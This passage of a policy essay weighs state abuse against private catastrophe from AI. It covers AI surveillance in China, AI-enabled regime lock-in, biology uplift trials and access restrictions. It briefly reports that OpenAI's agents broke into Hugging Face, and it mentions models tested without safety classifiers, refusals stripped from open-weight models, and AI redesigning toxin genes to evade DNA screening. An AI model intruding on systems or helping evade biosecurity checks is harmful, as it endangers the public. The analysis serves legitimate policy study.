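Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, although scholars disagree widely about how many. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in combat. He later raised his figure for the whole twentieth century to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in China's famine of 1958–62. Benjamin Valentino estimated in *Final Solutions* (2004) that between 60 million and 150 million people died in mass killings during the century.

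The disagreement is partly about evidence. Rummel attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule, using earlier estimates, many of which predated the opening of the Soviet archives. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could draw on research in those archives, wrote in 2011 that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million people, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Scholars also disagree about intent. Until 2005, Rummel did not count deaths in the Chinese famine, which are estimated at about 15 million to 55 million, as killings by the government.

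The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compiled mainly from news reports, records between 400,000 and 500,000 deaths from 1970 to 2020. The total is imperfect because it includes attackers who died, and because many of the attacks were by insurgent armies such as Islamic State, which for a time governed millions of people. Even so, on Valentino's lowest figure, mass killing took an average of 600,000 lives a year in the twentieth century, more than the database records for terrorism in half a century. A few regimes were responsible for most of the deaths from mass killing.

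These totals may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI, because they depend on the weapons people had, which for most terrorists were guns and bombs. Grey and Segerie cite a figure of 50–100 million deaths for the influenza pandemic of 1918, so one engineered virus of similar severity could kill as many people as a century of mass killing by governments. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that it won't happen. Even if private groups had a 6% chance each year of killing a million people, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that 50 years would pass without an attack on that scale. AI could also raise the yearly chance, so even a long period without an attack might not be much help in predicting the future.

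The record of governments may also be out of date, because past mass killings needed many people to find, guard and kill the victims, and AI could reduce that need.

### Cases that cross the line

A government can develop the same biological weapons that people fear from terrorists, but with a state's budget and secrecy. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, the KGB confiscated hospital records, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Customer checks by AI developers would do little to stop a programme like this, since the state could use its own model or approve its own scientists.

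Some private attackers are insiders who have a trusted actor's access. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, limiting dangerous knowledge to vetted researchers would not have excluded the attacker.

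A private group can also take over a state. The Khmer Rouge began as a small guerrilla movement in Cambodia and captured the capital in April 1975. In less than four years, their government caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths in a country of about 8 million people. It fell only when Vietnam invaded. A similar group today might use an open-weight model to organise its rebellion, and if it won, it would also have the old government's cameras and databases.

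The two kinds of misuse can also make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as biological weapons, disinformation and surveillance could interact and do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to take seriously. Harms interacted in this way in Germany in 1933, for example, when the Reichstag fire gave the government an excuse to issue a decree removing rights that protected its opponents.

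### Face recognition and unrest in China

These cases don't establish whether AI helps a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests part of that claim by examining whether local governments in China buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it prevents later unrest.

The researchers took records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 face recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

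The economists first compared purchases of face recognition with unrest in the previous quarter, allowing for lasting differences between prefectures (the areas below provinces) and for national changes over time. When unrest was one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

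A change in the local economy, for example, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets but is unlikely to affect police budgets directly. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A rise of one standard deviation in this weather-related unrest increased purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

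Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after they bought face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks. ICE, by contrast, hired thousands of people while it introduced ELITE. Such software may therefore replace some officers who patrol, even if it does not replace those who make arrests.

The effect of these purchases on later unrest is harder to measure. Police buy more face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and tested whether it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. They found that one standard deviation more face recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure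 of face recognition and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

Several checks support this interpretation. Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run places buying more technology. Neither a history of unrest nor police hiring explained the result.

The companies benefited too. Two years after a company won its first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for private customers. The economists attribute the increase partly to government data, such as street video, that companies can use to train their systems. They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to contracts, which lead to better software that the police can buy.

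However, the result has several limits:

- **Choice of places.** The weather is close to random, but police chose where to buy face recognition. Those places may have differed in ways the checks missed, for example by having more informants.
- **Precision.** In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect on later unrest just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It passes in some versions that allow for more local differences.
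- **Censorship.** GDELT relies on news reports, and China censors its media. The economists reply that censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.
- **Use.** A contract does not show how police used the software or whom they arrested.

Fewer protests also don't necessarily mean a regime will last longer. Beraja and colleagues write that their findings do not show that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

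### Exports and later tests

If face recognition helps local officials in China, other governments may want it too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. To allow for general differences in trade, the paper compares these deals with trade in other advanced technology, such as robots. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American companies showed no clear bias of this kind.

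Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections and other institutions. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a government determined to keep power might both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The data also come largely from public announcements, so they could miss secret deals.

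Among the world's 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each to import this technology, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies are richer on average, and the deals do not show how they used the systems. But a country could already have most of the equipment for top-down misuse when it elects a leader who wants to misuse it.

Later research on China partly supports the *AI-tocracy* result. One analysis used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared them with about 136,000 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable citywide effect. But surveillance may lose some of its effect over time. Surveys that coincided with two pilot projects in China suggest that people comply more with the government when new surveillance arrives, then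 less as they get used to it and learn which risks they can take.

Human agents may matter more than cameras. *Under Watchful Eyes*, published by the US Social Science Research Council, found that both reduce protests, but that only having more agents makes a citizen's complaint less likely to grow into unrest. The agents know the residents and can reassure them or promise to deal with their problems. Agents lose one performance point for failing to record daily inspections and patrols, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

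The government must also make sure these agents do their jobs. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's idea of a "two-layer panopticon". Zhang argues that information about citizens does not prevent protest unless local police and neighbourhood workers act on it, and that governments used to have little ability to check whether they were patrolling and reporting. If digital tools let a government watch its agents as closely as it watches the public, it could punish those who quietly ignored orders.

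Control over insiders may do more to keep a ruler in power than control over crowds, so a system that read generals' messages might help a dictator more than cameras in a public square. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, among authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after 1945, coups removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings about a tenth. *AI-tocracy* therefore measures the effect of AI on one of the less common threats to a dictator, though the two threats are not entirely separate, because an uprising can encourage a coup.

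### The autocrat's information problem

Those generals would know that someone was reading their messages, which would make the messages less useful. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that AI may give autocrats false information about the countries they rule because a machine-learning system depends on the data and corrections it receives.

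In a democracy, leaders can learn from elections, journalists and public debate that a policy is failing, although they may ignore the evidence. In an autocracy, fear and censorship distort this information. Citizens who know that the government reads their posts write what is safe, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model that the government trains on these posts and reports may wrongly predict that people support a policy. The leader then continues the policy and punishes its critics, which makes the next set of data even less reliable.

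During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the government took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI system trained on the same reports would have reproduced the exaggeration, and its apparent objectivity might have made the figures harder to challenge.

But the Communist Party survived the famine, so a regime can survive being misinformed. False information can make it more dangerous to its own people and its neighbours. False information is also a bigger problem for some kinds of surveillance than for others. A camera can identify a protester whatever he claims to believe, and phone records can show whom he met. A model that scores people's loyalty from their writing is much easier to fool. It might catch careless critics and miss a disloyal general who has spent years practising what to say.

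### Could a regime become permanent?

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what would allow a totalitarian regime to last, starting from how past ones ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, when later leaders with less faith in the system relaxed it. Caplan therefore sees succession as a major weakness of totalitarian rule. He sees freer countries as another threat, because they can defeat a totalitarian regime or show its leaders and citizens that another system works better.

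Technology could reduce the first weakness. Better surveillance or personality tests might help a regime exclude disloyal people from senior posts, and medicine that slowed ageing might keep the same ruler in power much longer. A world government would remove the second, since no independent countries would remain. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall.

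Caplan's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is a serious objection to Bostrom's combination of preventive policing and strong global governance. If a world government became a tyranny, nobody outside it could oppose it. A global body with narrow powers, such as inspecting laboratories, would be much less dangerous, as long as it could not expand those powers. Keeping countries independent is not a complete protection either, because they could all be dictatorships.

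In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years or more. They mean AI that can do at least everything a human worker can do and that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it.

The argument is that an institution's founders could store a detailed account of their goals in many places, with error correction to keep the copies from changing. Written goals become ambiguous when circumstances change, so the institution would also store AI systems that understood what the founders meant, and run them again whenever the goals needed interpreting. AI workers would then carry out the decisions without growing old or needing successors with different beliefs. If some began to behave differently, others could detect the change and replace them with earlier versions.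 The institution would also need enough economic and military power to defeat anyone who wanted to overthrow it.

This would address the succession problem that Caplan described. It might also reduce the autocrat's information problem, because AI workers could inspect a harvest in place of frightened officials. But nobody has built AI that can do all human work, and developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow its goals. The last step would also fail if several countries had AI of similar power and were willing to stop one another. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be possible with this technology, but they do not claim that a permanent dictatorship is likely. The founders could use the same methods to preserve a constitution that protected people's rights.

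Prolonging a regime matters even if the regime is not permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a constant 5% chance of ending each year. It would last 20 years on average and have a 0.6% chance of surviving for a century. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 0.5%, the average rises to 200 years and the chance of surviving for a century rises to 61%.

### Adding the two risks

An example with invented numbers shows how these differences affect who should have access. Suppose a country can give 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people access to a dangerous AI model. The chance that the state abuses the technology to take lasting control falls from 5% with 10 users to 2% with 1,000 and 1% with 100,000, because a larger group is harder to control and better able to expose or resist abuse. Each user also has a probability p of causing a private catastrophe over the same period. The formula for many users gives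 the chance that at least one of them causes one.

| People with access | State abuse | Private catastrophe if p = 0.00001 | Total | Private catastrophe if p = 0.0000001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.0001% | 5.00% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.00% | 3.00% | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 1.00% | 2.00% |

The totals add the two chances, so they double-count the chance that both disasters happen, but this makes little difference here. With the higher p, the middle option is safest, and giving access to 100,000 people is by far the most dangerous. With the lower p, the middle and wide options are almost equal, and the narrow option is the worst. Nobody knows the real value of p, and a hundredfold change in it reverses part of the ranking.

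The totals also give equal weight to the two disasters. If state abuse would last 200 years instead of 20, it might make sense to count it ten times as heavily. With the lower p, the weighted totals are about 50 for the narrow option, 20 for the middle one and 11 for the wide one, so wide access is clearly best. With the higher p, they are about 50, 21 and 73, so the middle option is still best, and wide access would become best only if state abuse counted more than about 62 times as heavily. Someone who thought that abuse would probably produce a permanent dictatorship might accept a weight that large.

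A private catastrophe could also be permanent. If an engineered virus might kill everyone, it would be reasonable to give that risk more weight than state abuse. With the higher p, the narrow option becomes safest once the private catastrophe gets more than about three times the weight. The possibility of a permanent disaster therefore doesn't automatically favour wide access.

The example also assumes that wider access makes state abuse less likely, which is one of the main points in dispute. If the chance of abuse were 2% however many people had access, the narrow option would be safest at either value of p. It would also be safest if good laws and oversight reduced the chance of abuse with 10 users from 5% to 1%. Wider access alone might not reduce abuse much, since the public would still lack the state's cameras and identity records. It could even increase the risk if a private attack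 led a frightened government to seize more power.

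## How much restricting access reduces the risk from individuals

Restricting access to the best AI model removes only the risk that the model adds, because a would-be attacker without it still has textbooks, search engines and weaker models. The example with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 users leaves out the remaining risk, since it counts everyone without access as harmless. If a model makes an attack u times as likely to succeed, a restriction that nobody evades cuts the risk from the people it excludes by 1 − 1/u. That is a 90% reduction if u is 10, but only 29% if u is 1.4. The reduction ends once those people can get a similar model elsewhere.

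The value of a restriction depends on how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do, and on how long the restriction lasts. Biology matters most, because engineered pathogens are the main reason for keeping some models from the public. Researchers know more about cyber attacks, which are easier to test.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. It gave 76 of them the internet without AI, and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block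 dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what the public could get from them.

The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions. The core sequence consisted of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

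The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people had finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same multiplier applied to real attacks, a perfect restriction would remove about 30% of the risk from beginners at the central estimate and 62% at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, it would increase the risk, because AI would have been making attackers less likely to succeed.

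An attack involves many tasks, so a small advantage at each could compound into a large one. If each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial, since completing the whole core sequence was an estimated 1.32 times as likely in the pooled analysis, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

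The participants' experience may explain why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

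### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The study also measured how the average beginner performed, whereas the danger may come from a few unusually able or persistent people who have more than eight weeks. Trained biologists might gain more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

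The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025, and later models may exceed it. Better models can correct errors such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer of these errors. Users' manual skill may improve more slowly, because better answers don't make their hands steadier.

Computer-based tests suggest a much larger uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study from the same year in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. If that multiplier applied to attacks, which nobody has shown, a perfect restriction would remove 76% of the risk. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models scored up to 60% above its expert baseline on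 open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But the models in the Hong trial also did well on written biology tests, and the people using them still struggled in the laboratory.

### Developers' own assessments

AI companies also assess their own models before release. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The Hong trial, a few months later, had less alarming results.

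The company Reflection reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It asked beginners to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Graders checked each plan against 14 criteria, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and that one result was a significant outlier, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

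The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A small trial can miss a real effect, and a comparison between two AI models doesn't show how much either adds to a web search. Reflection also had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already get. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

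### How restrictions wear off

A restriction on one company's model loses its value when another company publishes the weights of a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index behind this estimate, which combines many tests, was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

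In July 2026 the UK's AISI published a similar figure for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on computer networks. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results do not apply to other capabilities, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.

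Estimates also differ by method. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

Restricting a capability may slow down developers who try to imitate it. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading US models used 20 of the flaws to take full control of the target. Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them, although it does well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as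 a US official has alleged. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. If that explanation is right, blocking dangerous biology answers could also delay imitation, but the explanation is so far a guess based on a pattern in the scores.

An open-weight model may also refuse fewer requests even before anyone removes its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

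Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full model at once, without waiting for a comparable open-weight model. Misuse of an account is less serious because the company can close the account, but the restriction fails for as long as the misuse goes unnoticed.

Access restrictions can fail soon after a model's release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, to a limited group of organisations. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said it had found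 no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors.

The intrusion led to no known harm, and it gave only a few people access, far fewer than a public release would have. But a restriction on a biology model might have to stop every dangerous person, and customer checks work poorly against insiders such as a contractor's employee.

### Buying time

Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that if restrictions stop working within months, they are useful mainly for what people do in the meantime. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people and that some would try, but she objects to making permanent restriction the main response.

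Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner expects controls to become harsher as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that do it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and within a couple of years such a model may run on a gaming chip. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

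She proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this period. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

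Like Toner, Hendrycks and colleagues see nonproliferation as a way to gain time, though she reads their plan as an attempt to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. The two sides differ more on how much effort governments should put into restricting access.

She acknowledges a weak point in her argument. If AI advances very quickly, several new dangers could arrive together, and the buffers could be too short to complete the work. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

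An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much how defenders use the time a delay gives them. Suppose a public model creates a 3% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, which adds up to a 26.3% chance over ten years. If its release is delayed by four months and defenders do nothing in that time, the ten-year risk falls to 25.5%. If they halve the yearly risk before release, it falls to 14%, even without counting the delay.

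### What four months is enough for

Software companies can fix many security bugs in four months. Mozilla fixed 423 in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to more capable models and partly to the developers' better methods of directing them and filtering the results, so access alone might not have been enough.

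A patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months because some users are slow to update. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks from them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had done something similar, for about $1,000 per Firefox release, with patches that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Four months may be plenty of time for a browser that updates itself but far too little for a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily switch off.

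Biological defences vary even more. Toner's suggestions include DNA order screening, in which the company making the DNA checks the customer and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this measure, which doesn't depend on restricting AI.

Within four months, a government could plausibly require companies that already have screening software to use it on every order. Bringing in suppliers abroad would take much longer, and a supplier that doesn't screen weakens the system for everyone. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents outperformed the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, one of which tested the limits of this screening, so screening companies would have to keep testing their software against new models. Screening also can't stop somebody who already has a dangerous sample.

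Vaccine capacity takes even longer to build. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and they depended on years of earlier research. A government could order masks and sign contracts with manufacturers in four months, but it couldn't build and staff a factory or develop the universal flu vaccine Toner would like.

These projects have to start before a closed model is released. Toner points out that better forecasts also lengthen the buffer. In early 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help beginners make known pathogens. On that view, governments have had more than a year to prepare, which is longer than any of the estimated gaps between open and closed models.

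### Costs to the people left out

Restricting access delays attackers, but it also delays defenders who aren't on the list. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, and the US government objected to its plan to add about 70 more, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Mozilla's experience suggests that a software maker with a similar number of hidden flaws but no access would have kept finding them at the old rate, while attackers waited for an open model that could find them too.

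Open models can help such defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both can be right, since a company with skilled engineers is much better able to use an open model than a hospital is.

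Restricting access also hurts researchers. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires a model's weights. In biology, the same help that makes a model dangerous is useful to honest students. If AI makes a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a restriction takes that advantage away from thousands of students for every attacker it hinders. Vetting can restore access for some students, but only those with an institution to vouch for them and the patience to apply.

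A short restriction has fewer drawbacks than an open-ended one. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date. Two weeks gives the partners time to find flaws, but many people who depend on the software would not have installed the fixes by then.

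### Measuring whether restriction is worth its cost

The most useful measurement would be a laboratory trial comparing a restricted model with the best model anyone can download, because the difference between them is what people lose when access is restricted. If 6.6% of people using the downloadable model completed the work and the restricted model doubled that share, researchers would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial should also include people with some training in biology, who might be able to do more with the same answers.

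Governments would need an estimate of the delay in biology, since the existing estimates mostly cover hacking or general ability. AISI or CAISI could produce one by removing the refusals from open-weight models and testing them on the same laboratory problems as closed models. Developers could report how many unauthorised people had used a restricted model and how long it took to detect them. If a company had a four-month lead and discovered intruders two months into it, it would have lost half of the delay, at least against those intruders.

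The value of that delay would depend on how much defences had improved by the time an equivalent open model appeared. Useful measures would include the share of computers with the latest security updates and the share of DNA orders that suppliers screened. If those figures had barely changed, the restriction would have postponed the danger without reducing it.

To measure how much a restriction hinders legitimate users, developers could publish how many legitimate applicants they had turned away or kept waiting, and follow some of them to see what work they had to abandon. They could get a more reliable estimate by admitting some qualified applicants at random and comparing how many flaws each group repaired. The case for continuing a restriction would be weakest if a downloadable model gave beginners just as much help in the laboratory, because restricting the closed model would then hinder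 defenders while barely slowing attackers.

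## Surveillance in response to biological threats

If attackers can eventually download a model as capable as the restricted ones, a government that fears an engineered pathogen has to look for the attackers, or for the disease once they release it. It can do this in several ways, most of which involve far less surveillance than watching everyone.

### From sewage to constant monitoring

Wastewater testing is the least intrusive form of this surveillance. People infected with many kinds of virus shed it in their faeces, often before they feel ill, so a laboratory that samples a city's sewage can detect an outbreak without learning who is infected. Most tests detect one known pathogen. A newer method sequences all the genetic material in the sample, and AI can help search it for a sequence that is spreading unusually fast or looks engineered. Wastewater testing reveals nothing about a person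 who is still preparing an attack, and it becomes less anonymous as the sampled area shrinks. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested the 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two infected students who had no symptoms.

Checks on purchases and laboratories affect only people who order DNA, buy certain equipment or work with dangerous organisms. They could reveal a customer who orders pieces of a virus, or a laboratory whose stocks don't match its records. AI can help people evade these checks, and it can also strengthen them. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the genes of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI could also spot small orders placed with different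 suppliers that fit together into one genome, but only if the suppliers pooled their customer records, which would make the check more intrusive.

Reviewing people's conversations with AI models reaches many more people than screening DNA orders, and it reveals more about each of them, because users tell a chatbot things they would never tell a DNA supplier. A conversation can show what someone intends as well as what they want to know. AI selects the conversations for staff to read. The review misses anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

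Location tracking covers everybody who carries a phone. After an outbreak, it can show who was near an infected person, and investigators could look for phones that were near where the pathogen was released. AI can work out from this data where people live, whom they meet and when they break from their routines. But tracking reveals little about whether someone is preparing an attack, because a visit to a laboratory looks the same whatever the visitor is planning. It is therefore much more intrusive than DNA screening and probably worse at preventing an attack.

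Of these measures, only constant monitoring of everyone, with AI interpreting the recordings as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, might catch a careful person who works alone, already owns the equipment and uses a downloaded model.

### How chat logs reached the police

AI companies already review users' conversations, and a mass shooting in Canada has led them to work more closely with the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (Malay Mail, 2026) lists her mother and brother among the dead,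 along with five children and a teacher at the local secondary school.

OpenAI first argued that the account had not shown a credible risk of serious harm, and that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives, and the justice minister threatened new legislation (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI that the company would report the same account if it discovered it today.

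This change began before the shooting. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's reviewers could already refer imminent threats to the police in 2025. O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago", which puts the decision before the shooting. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI can report a user who has not discussed the target, method and timing of an attack. Her letter does not mention reviewing accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. The shooter had also opened another account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. After the shooting, OpenAI made new commitments to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and work further on the criteria with the Canadian government.

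OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Software scans conversations and behaviour for signs of danger. Trained staff read what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, and refer the most worrying cases for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to other people.

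OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. It did not publish figures for earlier quarters, name the countries involved, or give the number of arrests, so outsiders can't tell how much its practice has changed or how often it was right. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including this information.

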